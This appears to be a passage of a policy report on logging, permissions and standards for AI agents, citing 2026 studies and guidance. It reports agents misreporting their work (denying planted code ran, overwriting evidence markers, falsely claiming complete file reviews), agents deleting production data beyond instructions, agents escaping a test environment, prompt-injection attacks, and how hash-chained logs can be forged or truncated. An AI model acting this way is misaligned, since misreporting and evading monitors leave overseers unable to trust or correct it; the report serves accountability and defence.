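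In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which these records did not match. They gave 15 models a small data task in a folder with a planted file. The file had the same name as a standard component of the programming language Python, so Python could load it by mistake. If loaded, the file left a marker on the disk and then handed over to the real component, so the task still worked. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files.

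The planted code ran in 62 of 90 trials. In 49 of those 62, the agent's final report didn't mention the problem. In three reports the agent denied that the code had run, although in one of those trials outside records showed that it had run 19 times. The text that agents wrote while working was also a poor guide to whether the code ran. In 29 trials the agent recognised how the planted file worked, but the code still ran in 10 of them.

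The final state of the disk could mislead too, because agents deleted or overwrote the marker in 10 trials. In another trial, the agent saved its own report where the marker would have been, so a check of that file alone counted an execution that never happened. The researchers could identify these cases only by comparing the commands with the outside record of file changes.

### Why the agent's account is weak evidence

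The rebuilt incidents showed that agents often leave harm out of their final messages, but agents also misreport ordinary work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, that were small enough for the model to take in at once. They counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's tool results.

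Agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 409 of these they claimed to have read everything, and in another 213 they didn't disclose the gap. The final report was misleading in 80% of incomplete reviews, or about 55% of all runs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. A language model judged the claims in each report, but the count of files read came directly from the tool calls.

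Nobody had told these agents to hide anything. Normally, no software checks the closing message against the tool results before the user reads it. An investigator can still use the message to decide where to look first, and in 152 runs the agent did report that its review was incomplete.

Reasoning text can reveal an agent's plan before the agent acts on it. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring such text would likely have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if the system had been running. But OpenAI also reported that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is substantially harder to monitor, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing out its reasoning. Developers have a reason to keep the raw text from outsiders, because competitors could train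 models on it.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that reasoning text may help a monitor catch bad behaviour without accurately describing what drove the model's choice, and may describe it accurately without helping the monitor. Neither property makes the text a record of actions, because an agent that writes "I'll check which services use this volume" may never do so.

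### What an entry must contain

A useful log entry records the exact action, who took it, for whom, under which permission, on what information and with what result. It also needs a way to be matched with other companies' records.

The table shows these fields filled in for two invented actions. In one, a coding agent deletes an old staging volume after a second developer approves the deletion. In the other, the baker accepts the 23 cm proofing baskets as a substitute, and her agent buys them.

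| Field | Deletion | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Entry 2, 3 December 2026, 14:02:11; request D-118 | Entry 31, 1 December 2026, 10:15:40; order B-204 |
| Who acted | Coding agent, version 2.4, and the model it used | Shopping agent, version 5.1, and the model it used |
| For whom | The developer who set the task | The baker |
| Permission | A one-hour key for volume 7 only; a second developer's approval at 14:01:30 | Payment mandate for up to $100; the baker's approval of 23 cm baskets at 10:14:05 |
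| Exact action | Delete volume 7 | Buy twelve round cane baskets, 23 cm across, for $88 in total |
| Information | Hosting company's list at 14:00:52: volume 7 is staging, no service uses it, a separate backup exists | Shop's offer at 10:12:20: size, price, Thursday delivery, returns accepted |
| Result | Host confirmed the deletion; a new list omits volume 7 | Card payment approved; shop issued a receipt; $12 left in the mandate |
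| Other records | Hosting company's log | Shop's order and card company's payment record |

A single missing field can make the rest of a log entry useless for a particular question. If the entry shows only that the agent "deleted a volume", nobody can tell whether it deleted the one the second developer approved. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, the log can't show whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many other events it records. The proper finding is then "undecidable", not a violation or a clean result.

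The permission field is easy to fill in badly. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a teaching example in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email to a press address, the agent's log contains a confirmation clicked in the chat window. But the firm's policy requires an approval that names the recipient and the attachment and comes from a separate server that issues permissions. That server has no approval for this email, so sending the email violated the policy.

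When an agent needs a person's approval to act, its own log shouldn't be the only evidence that the approval was given. Even a genuine approval doesn't show what the person understood.

The information field usually takes the most space because it covers what the agent had read before it acted. It is also the most useful field for telling a careless decision from a reasonable one based on bad data. If the hosting company's list had wrongly labelled a production volume as staging, this field would show it.

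*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) also proposes recording waivers, which are decisions that a rule doesn't apply. People often make these decisions in conversation or by email, so a log of tool calls would miss them.

### A hash chain with three entries

A log is less useful if someone can edit it without detection. A common protection uses hashes, short values that software computes from data and that change when the data changes. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on that entry's content and the previous entry's hash.

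The example below uses a toy rule that a reader can check by hand. The hash is the last three digits of

7 × previous hash + 13 × number of rows

| Entry | Action | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read 12 rows | 000 | 0 + 156 = 156 | 156 |
| 2 | Delete 340 rows | 156 | 1,092 + 4,420 = 5,512 | 512 |
| 3 | Add 5 rows | 512 | 3,584 + 65 = 3,649 | 649 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "delete 34 rows" to make the loss look smaller. Recomputing its hash gives 1,092 + 442 = 1,534, or 534, but the stored hash is 512. If the forger also replaces 512 with 534, entry 3 no longer matches, because it still lists 512 as the previous hash. If the forger then recomputes entry 3, its hash becomes 803 and the chain is consistent again. At that point nobody can detect the forgery unless somebody outside has kept the original final hash, 649.

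The toy rule is also easy to cheat, since deleting 1,340 rows gives 512 as well. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permission system for agents that computes each entry's SHA-256 hash from the previous hash, the entry's number and its content. Its checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports where it first breaks.

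Removing entries from the end of a log is harder to detect than altering one in the middle. If someone removes entry 3, the last entry, the first two still pass every check. An outside copy of the hash 649 would expose the removal, but a copy made after entry 2 would show only 512, which matches the shortened log. The less often the outside copy is updated, the more entries someone can remove unnoticed. In *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), the agent's system keeps a local chain and periodically records a commitment to it on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls.

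Checking the hashes won't detect an action that was never logged. If the agent also emptied a second table and its software didn't write an entry, all three hashes would pass and the outside copy of 649 would match. The checks would also pass if an entry was false when the software wrote it.

### Why a log needs a second writer

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested these weaknesses on real coding agents. They modified one agent so that it left the model's reply out of its record in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14. The agent's own hash-chain check passed in all 28 runs.

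Some records also had gaps when no one had altered them. SWE-agent, a widely used research program, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. Its records were missing calls for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Only 33 of the 365 unaltered records in the study would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

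The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks. In every one, the only record came from the program that ran the agent. That program is part of the agent, so strictly speaking, its record isn't an action log.

The proposed remedy was a separate process that recorded the messages to and from the model, the programs started and the files changed. Comparing this record with the agent's own record exposed all 28 false records. In a harder test, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so results for longer jobs could differ. The separate process recorded only whether a program reported success or failure, not everything it printed.

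The second record often already exists for actions that affect other companies. A hosting company records deletions, a card company records payments and a mail server records messages. In another part of Zhao's example, the mail server shows four emails with attachments while the agent's signed log shows three. Comparing the two reveals the extra email but doesn't prove that the agent sent it, because a person might have used the same account.

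### Stopping, recovering and finding the cause

Logging a deletion after it happens can't prevent it. Prevention requires a monitor that checks each request first and can block it. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record. That is short enough to check and record every tool call, although it doesn't include time spent waiting for a person's approval.

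Alerting a person can help when harm builds up over many steps. In the trials by Yang and colleagues, the planted code ran in 62 trials and ran again at a later step in 45 of them. Someone alerted to the first execution might have prevented the later ones. At PocketOS, a single request deleted the volume, so an alert afterwards would have been too late.

A log helps with recovery by showing what to restore and from what time. If an agent deleted 340 rows at 14:02:11, the company can restore those rows from a backup made before then and keep later changes to other tables. The company still needs the backup unless the log stores every deleted row, in which case the log also becomes a second copy of the company's sensitive data.

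Finding the cause depends less on an outside record. Dai and colleagues asked three language models to identify the fault the coding agent had been dealing with in each run. The models succeeded in 74% to 91% of runs with the agent's own record, compared with at most 17% with only the final code. Adding the outside record hardly changed the results.

An engineer fixing her own company's agent can learn a lot from a log that the agent's software wrote, but a customer who suspects the company of hiding something needs better evidence. When researchers carefully altered such records, one model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, detected 37% of the alterations.

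### Evidence in a payment dispute

An article on Mondaq calls some disputed purchases "misauthorized". The customer delegated something, and the agent, card and shop were genuine, but the purchase went beyond what she expected. Proof that nobody stole her card doesn't settle such a dispute. According to the article, the customer, shop, payment company and agent platform may each have a plausible account of what happened but only part of the record.

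Suppose the baker complains that she ordered 22 cm baskets and received 23 cm ones. Her original terms support her, but the shop's order shows that the shop sent what the agent bought, and the card company can confirm that $88 was within her limit. The decisive record is her approval at 10:14:05. If it names 23 cm baskets, her complaint is weak. If it shows only that she accepted "a substitute", the records don't show whether she knew the size.

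Payment mandates can supply some of this evidence. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines one signed mandate for what the customer is buying and a linked one for the payment, each with a receipt, and describes how the mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute.

PayPal, which has an interest in the use of such mandates, says they give merchants "dispute-grade evidence". A mandate can prove that the baker set a $100 limit or approved a particular basket, but it can't show whether the agent overlooked an identical set for $70. For that, she would need the agent's action log, including the offers it had read, and the agent's provider probably has the only copy.

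Lawyers writing on Mondaq advise companies to check whether their contracts give them access to agent logs and mandate records. They also ask whether a company could link the records to a particular payment, show that the records are genuine and stop their routine deletion once a dispute begins. The baker probably couldn't negotiate such access.

The Paypers reports that Chargebacks911, which sells software for handling payment disputes, recommends recording the customer's permission when they give it and logging the agent's behaviour throughout the purchase. The company would profit if shops followed this advice, but the advice is sound because saving a conversation at the time is easier than reconstructing it months later. Who pays still depends on the payment method and the law that covers it, even when the record is complete.

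### Learning from other companies' incidents

A company can fix its own agent using a private log, but other companies learn only what it publishes. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. They couldn't see the companies' logs, so they filled gaps in the reports with neutral guesses when they rebuilt the incidents.

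The Hugging Face attack shows the value of outside access to agents' logs. Because METR could read the agents' messages and transcripts, it was able to report that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Other developers would have learned much less from a press release saying only that agents had escaped a test environment.

Companies do not need to publish whole logs. A shared report could list the order of the tool calls, the type of permission, the warning signs and the result, without customers' names or data. The company that had the incident would still choose what to leave out, unless an outside investigator could compare the report with the log.

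A common format would make reports from different companies easier to compare. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome. But according to a vendor's blog post (Cowper, 2026), the draft doesn't specify how long companies must keep records or whether the recorder must be independent of the agent.

### Personal data and storage

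The most informative logs also intrude the most on privacy. An agent that searches a mailbox for one invoice may read medical news from the user's sister, and a full log would copy it. Logged commands can contain passwords, so someone who steals the log may also gain access to other systems.

Software can replace a password with the name of the key before writing the log entry. It can also store a hash of a document instead of the document itself, as in Zhao's email example. Anyone who still has the file can later use the hash to prove that it is the one the agent sent. Hashing protects short data such as phone numbers poorly, because anyone can hash every possible number until one matches.

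*aiAuthZ* allows old data to be deleted while keeping the chain intact. It encrypts the sensitive content and computes each entry's hash from a digest of the content, which is itself a hash. When the retention period ends, the system deletes the encrypted content but keeps the digest and the outcome of each decision. The chain still passes its checks, and the system records the deletion as a new entry.

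Redaction removes content that a later investigation may need. A retailer that erases purchase details after 30 days will have little evidence about the purchase if a customer disputes the charge after 60. The retention limit should therefore depend on how long people have to complain, with an exception for records already in dispute.

The storage needed looks manageable in the one experiment that measured it. The outside record kept by Dai and colleagues took up 2.78 times as much space as the agents' own records, mostly because two agents rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers saved each version. They calculate that 1.08 times as much space would have been enough. A company could save more space by keeping full details only for deletions, payments and outgoing messages, but it would lose some of the information explaining why the agent acted.

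### Surveillance and control of the evidence

A coding agent's log also records what the programmer using it asked, when she worked and how often she approved a request within two seconds. An employer could use the log to judge her performance, but she might then use a private tool that nobody logs for awkward tasks, leaving the company with less evidence than before.

Access rules can reduce this risk. The company could replace names with codes, let only an incident team connect the codes to people, and log every search of the records. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed to check the rule, with limits on access and retention. But employees have to trust the employer to follow its own rules unless a contract or outside body enforces them.

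Customers have a similar problem with vendors. According to a draft on the website of the IETF, a body that develops internet standards, operators can change the logs they control, so an independent party needs to hold the evidence. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, still requires trust in the operator if the operator also runs the log.

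The vendor can give the customer a copy of the log's latest hash after each task, which costs almost nothing and lets the customer detect later edits. The hash can't reveal actions that the vendor never logged. For those, the customer needs a record from someone else and a right to obtain it.

The company that supplies the language model may have such a record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched their outside record exactly. The provider's copies are useful when one company makes the agent and another supplies the model. When Codex CLI runs an OpenAI model, or Claude Code runs an Anthropic one, the same company controls both records. A customer who distrusts that company would have to rely on the hosting company, the card company or a monitor on her own computer.

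## Standards and binding rules for agents so far

Few of the limits and logs described so far are compulsory. Most official publications about agents are guidance, which companies can ignore without penalty. Voluntary standards are more precise than this guidance. Card networks bind companies through contracts and can fine those that break the rules. Laws are also binding, but most of those that now apply to agents were written for people or simpler software.

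### NIST's first proposals

Advice on agents from NIST, the US institute for measurement and technical standards, matters because federal agencies and many private companies base their security practices on its publications. NIST can't fine a company for ignoring that advice.

In February 2026 NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. The initiative sets no requirements of its own for companies.

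The same month, NIST proposed a more specific project in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Before starting the work, NIST sought advice on how a company should identify its agents and what information about each agent is essential. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reports that NIST also wanted advice on auditing, prompt injection and non-repudiation, which means having enough proof that nobody can later deny an action.

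According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project did not aim to manage access for outside agents from untrusted sources. It therefore covered a company's own coding agent but not a stranger's shopping agent visiting an online shop. NIST has since decided to include consumer uses, according to a talk by NIST's Ryan Galluzzo reported in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He said the paper had drawn around 650 responses, most with dozens of pages attached. Respondents were divided over whether to write new standards for agents or adapt existing ones, and the larger group preferred to adapt.

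In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* described unsafe habits in early agent projects:

- People give agents their own passwords, which makes it hard to tell who acted.
- They use long-lived keys that work for anyone who finds them, and often leave them unprotected in ordinary files.
- They grant agents much broader access than a task needs.
- They run agents under their own accounts on their own computers.
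- They rely so heavily on approvals that users learn to click "allow" without thinking.

PocketOS had at least two of these problems, since its agent found a key with account-wide access in a file unrelated to its task. NIST warns that even an agent with tight limits may look for forgotten credentials, so a company has to clean up its old keys as well as restrict the agent.

To reduce approval requests, AI companies are working on "flight plans", in which a user approves a set of actions in advance. But this wouldn't help users recognise a dangerous step, such as the test run in the Replit rebuild.

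### The ten design tenets

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. Booth wrote it with two NIST colleagues and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE. The table lists what the principles require when taken together, as summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The examples in the table are invented.

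| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent has its own identity | A hosting company's log names the coding agent, not the developer whose password it borrowed |
| The identity leads back to whoever launched the agent | The log also shows which developer started it |
| Access is minimal | An agent that manages web domains can't delete storage |
| Access is temporary | A key for Monday's task no longer works on Thursday |
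| Access is revocable | The developer can cancel the key while the agent is running |
| People take part when the stakes rise | Deleting customer data requires approval, but reading a test file doesn't |
| Permissions are separate from the agent's decisions | A malicious web page may persuade the agent to attempt a deletion but can't give it permission |
| The agent can't alter the tamper-evident record of its actions | An agent that deletes a table can't also delete the log entry about it |

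In a "confused deputy" attack, someone without access to a system tricks a program that has access into using it for them. In EchoLeak, for example, the attacker couldn't read the victim's mailbox but tricked Copilot, which could. Biometric Update reports that stopping such an attack takes several of these protections together, namely delegation, least privilege, separate permissions and deterministic access decisions. A deterministic decision is always the same for the same request under the same rules, which a language model can't guarantee.

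NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every one of the ten tenets, so a company can't assume that a product it buys today satisfies them all. NIST plans to demonstrate the tenets in its laboratory with commercially available technology and publish a practice guide with example designs. Companies are meant to apply the tenets according to the risk of what their agents do, and no inspector checks whether they have.

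The reconstructed incidents support the tenets' emphasis on permissions outside the model. But the tenets deal with access, so they won't improve an agent's choice of product, and neither will spending limits.

Other groups give similar advice. The Coalition for Secure AI has published an industry guide to the same subject, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) recommends giving each agent a unique cryptographic identity, keeping a registry of trusted agents, denying access to agents not in it, and replacing long-lived keys with temporary ones. The details of the NSA's advice come from a vendor's blog post, *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*. Despite the post's title, the advisory is not binding.

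### Guidance on agents that escape control

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA (the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), lists ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also apply to companies that use such agents. The practices concern existing agents, although the document uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, because a September 2026 executive order directs US agencies to call AI this in official communications.

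The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be "explicit or implicit", which matters for cases like PocketOS. Cursor's written rule in that case mentioned only git commands, but its purpose plainly extended to deleting a database. Nobody had asked for the deletion, so it probably meets the definition even though it happened outside training and testing.

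"Uninstructed" also means that no attacker directed the action, so the definition excludes EchoLeak and other prompt injections. This leaves out many attacks researchers have demonstrated, but few of the harms ROGUE-AI recorded in real use. The definition is harder to apply when an agent follows an instruction but acts on the wrong target. The DataTalks.Club agent had permission to delete duplicates, and its operator might call the loss of the live platform either an uninstructed action or a badly executed instruction.

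National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the ten practices in detail. The practices on permitted actions are to define each agent's scope, grant it the least access it needs and send its network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed addresses. Operators should also expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in this setup, and have a fast way to shut an agent down.

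The document also says operators should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that can reconstruct the agent's tool calls and reasoning, including calls that the system rejected. Rejected calls can reveal near misses. The agent must not be able to reach the logs or interfere with the monitors. After an incident, people should check the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them.

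Before restarting an agent, the operator should test whether the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. This resembles the method used in the rebuilt incidents and is a better test than asking the agent whether it will behave. The practices also recommend independent external auditors, but companies do not have to hire one or publish the result.

Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims exposed. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he stands to gain from demand for protection. The NIST guidance does advise developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that weren't the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' response teams. But it gives victims no right to this information, and a developer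 that fears bad publicity can refuse.

National Law Review expects the practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. That is plausible because courts often consider official guidance in negligence cases, but the document says it isn't legal or compliance guidance. NIST's own August post and Singapore's framework both came earlier, so the article is wrong to call the document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agentic AI.

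MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will also update its main incident-response guide and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. It may revise its guide to managing logs as well. Ordinary companies may find these updates more useful than practices written for the developers of the most capable models.

### Singapore's framework

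Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is voluntary and meant for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It recommends that they assess and limit risks before deployment, make particular people accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly.

Under the framework, limiting permitted actions means restricting an agent's tools and data and choosing the points at which a person must approve an action. Keeping records means monitoring agents after deployment and being able to trace what they did. The framework has a broader audience than the US practices on control incidents, but neither comes with a certificate or regular inspection.

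### OWASP's list of risks

OWASP is a non-profit best known for its lists of common security flaws in websites. In December 2025 it published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list for people who build or defend agents.

| Risk | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden or misleading text changes what the agent tries to do |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
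| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses credentials or inherited trust beyond what their owner intended |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool or other component from an outside party is malicious or altered |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that nobody meant it to run |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information in the agent's memory affects later tasks |
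| Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from one another |
| Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to other agents and systems |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent seems reliable |
| Rogue agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose and acts harmfully |

NHIMG's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 identity risks* explains how two of these differ. Tool misuse can occur when an agent combines a harmless action with a destructive request to another system. In identity and privilege abuse, an agent inherits someone's credentials or trust and goes beyond what that person intended. The PocketOS incident fits both descriptions, so a company counting its incidents by OWASP category could get different totals depending on who sorted them.

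The OWASP list is useful as a reminder of what to test, but it has no pass mark. Two companies could both claim to have addressed tool misuse, one by telling its agent to be careful and the other by giving it credentials that don't allow it to delete anything. The second measure is much stronger, but the list gives a customer no way to compare them. A claim of "OWASP compliance" means little unless the company also publishes its tests and results.

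Accidents are also less prominent in the list than attacks. It has no category for acting on the wrong target, the most common cause of real-world harm in ROGUE-AI, so such cases would usually have to go under tool misuse.

### Technical standards that agents can already use

Some widely used standards could enforce many of NIST's tenets today. They weren't designed for agents, but in its August post NIST recommends several of them as a starting point.

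| Specification | What it does | Use with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Gives an app limited access without the user's password | An agent can read a calendar but not send mail |
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program its own verifiable identity | A database can tell the agent from the developer |
| DPoP | Ties an access token to a secret key | A thief who copies only the token can't use it |
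| Rich Authorization Requests | Describes a permission in detail | An agent can make one payment of $98 to one shop |

The PocketOS case shows how much depends on using the right standard. Crane needed a credential that could change web domains and do nothing else. Rich Authorization Requests can express such a permission, but Railway would have had to support the standard. DPoP might not have helped, because the agent could have used both the token and the secret key if they had been on the same computer.

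The IETF publishes most of these specifications and is developing others. One draft, Transaction Tokens, would pass information about a permission along a chain of people, agents and services, so that access could shrink with each handover but not grow. For example, a coding agent allowed to read one table could ask a second agent to read it, but couldn't give that agent access to the whole database. Sharif's proposed log format is also an IETF draft. Anyone can submit one, so a draft's presence on the IETF's website isn't an endorsement.

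Engineers can test whether two programs exchange OAuth messages correctly. An agent with far too much access can still pass, because the test doesn't check whether its permissions are sensible.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to assess its risks and choose controls, and the standard's list of controls includes event logs. Outside auditors can certify compliance, which is a stronger check than any of the guidance above provides. But the certificate covers the organisation's management process, so an auditor can award it without testing whether a particular agent will wipe a database.

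EN 304 223, a standard on the security of AI systems from the European standards body ETSI, is more concrete. It limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs, and requires operators to log the actions of the system and its users. These rules cover AI in general but suit agents well. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

### Visa's and Mastercard's rules

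Card networks have more leverage than standards bodies, because a company that wants to accept or arrange card payments has to follow their rules. According to an article on Mondaq, Visa requires companies that let users place orders through AI agents to register with the network. They must then do three things:

1. Verify and authenticate the user's instruction.
2. Enforce payment controls that match what the user delegated.
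3. Keep records of the authorisation and the details of each transaction.

Of the rules covered here, these come closest to requiring both a limit and a log for a purchasing agent. If the baker tells her agent to spend up to $40 on ink, the provider should record that limit and block the $400 order. But if the provider's form has no place for a spending limit, the provider may have a record only of her request for ink. A signed payment mandate under AP2 or Verifiable Intent could provide better evidence.

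The article, written by lawyers, also offers advice on such gaps that goes beyond its account of Visa's rules. The lawyers suggest recording the type of purchase, the maximum amount, the permitted shops, the timing and how much the agent may decide for itself. They consider a checkbox or voice prompt insufficient because the record has to show what the customer reviewed and when. If the customer narrows or withdraws permission, the change should take effect before the next transaction.

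The network can enforce its rules with fines, which a provider can probably avoid by complying. But a fine wouldn't refund the baker. She isn't a party to the agreement between Visa and the provider, so she would probably have to rely on her own contract or on consumer law.

According to the article, Visa and Mastercard both want to slow adoption, get users to define precisely what they are delegating, and keep transactions secure. Slower adoption is a surprising aim for companies that earn money from payments, though many disputed purchases could cost them more than a delay.

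These rules cover only card payments, so they wouldn't apply if the baker's agent paid by bank transfer or committed her to a fee by email.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to keep logs, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. Three of its articles divide the work:

- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates.
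- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months too. It must also follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system.

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Article 12 sets out the purposes logs must serve but, for most systems, doesn't list the fields they must contain. A company could log every tool call without recording which approval allowed it. Detailed technical standards could specify which fields to record.

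For most high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance before selling the system. National authorities can investigate afterwards and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies. These sanctions are far stronger than any attached to guidance, but they don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

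### Whether a coding or shopping agent is high-risk

Most coding and shopping agents probably won't count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, not by how freely it acts or how much access it has. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit and essential infrastructure, but not general programming or shopping.

| Use of an agent | High-risk? | Reason |
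|---|---|---|
| Correcting dates on a shop's invoices | Probably not | General programming isn't listed |
| Buying proofing baskets | Probably not | Shopping isn't listed |
| Deciding whether a shopper can have a loan | Usually | The list covers assessments of people's creditworthiness |
| Rating programmers from their activity logs | Usually | The list covers monitoring and evaluating workers |
| Running a safety component of a power network | Usually | The list covers safety components of electricity supply |

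There are exceptions for some narrow or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk, but they don't apply if the system profiles people.

An agent can wipe a production database without belonging to any of these categories. The PocketOS agent could do enormous damage to a business, but its purpose was ordinary software development, so the Act's logging duties would probably not have covered it even if they had been in force in the United States.

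A company can change an agent's classification by changing its use. An employer that sets up a general-purpose agent to rank staff for promotion may become the provider under Article 25 and take on the provider's duties. Those would include the logging duties, although the original developer might control much of the information needed to meet them.

The deployer duties don't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a parent who asks an agent to buy a tent wouldn't have to keep logs for six months. This exemption is sensible, but it leaves the provider with most of the evidence if the purchase goes wrong.

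### Consumer and payment law

Regulators can already apply general laws to agents. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority advised businesses that they are as responsible for what their AI agents do when dealing with consumers as they are for what their employees do. A shop can't excuse a false statement about refunds by blaming its agent. The advice concerns businesses' own agents, so it offers less guidance on agents that customers use to deal with a shop.

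EU payment law is stricter for many purchases. When a customer initiates an online payment, her bank must normally authenticate her in two ways and link her approval to a specific amount and recipient. The baker could satisfy this by approving a $94 basket from a named shop. But if she permits her agent on Monday to spend up to $100 at any suitable shop by Wednesday, neither the amount nor the recipient is known when she approves. There are exemptions, such as those for some small payments and trusted recipients, but companies that want agents to shop unattended will have to design them to fit these rules.

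In the United States, protection still depends mainly on older rules for bank transfers and credit cards. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, told a conference in 2026 that credit card regulations currently provide the legal protection against fraudulent online purchases by agents. She welcomed the industry's work on evidence but said long-term trust would require regulation, Biometric Update reports.

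The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, could help people whose agents destroy their files. It will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation if a defective product destroys data they don't use professionally, such as family photographs. The directive wouldn't cover the loss of PocketOS's customer database or compensate someone merely because an agent bought an overpriced tent.

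Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This could give a customer access to an agent's log that she would otherwise never see. But the order covers only evidence the company has, so it doesn't in itself require anyone to create a log.

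## The argument for agent-specific standards, premise by premise

The case for standards written specifically for agents has five premises:

1. Agents take consequential actions on a growing scale.
2. Their failures fall into a few types that recur across vendors.
3. Existing practice and law don't prevent those failures, or leave nobody able to show who was responsible.
4. Defined limits and reliable logs would prevent some of the failures and settle disputes about others.
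5. A shared standard achieves this better than each firm's own design.

The conclusion needs all five premises. Someone who accepts only the first four could let each company set its own limits and decide what to log, and someone who rejects the third could ask companies to follow the security rules they already have.

### Growing use, mostly in code

The first premise clearly holds for coding agents, given the traces they leave on GitHub and the doubled output at the company that He and colleagues studied. The evidence for purchasing agents is much weaker, because nobody publishes how much these agents spend without approval.

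Sceptics can therefore object that standards would address a problem that mostly does not exist yet. TechNet, a network of technology executives, asked NIST to recognise the technology's "infancy" and leave room for experiments. Anthropic (2026) conceded in a filing to the same consultation that its list of threats came from its own research and test attacks, not from observed incidents. It added that most attackers still earn more from phishing and ransomware than they could from attacking agents.

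Anthropic nonetheless concludes that companies should strengthen their defences now, before criminals have a strong financial reason to test them. A better reply is that Anthropic's concession concerns attacks, but most of the real-world harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue involved no attacker. Companies have already lost data because of agents that nobody was trying to subvert.

A standard for coding agents can therefore draw on recorded losses, whereas one for purchasing agents would mostly be a precaution against future use.

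### Whether different products fail alike

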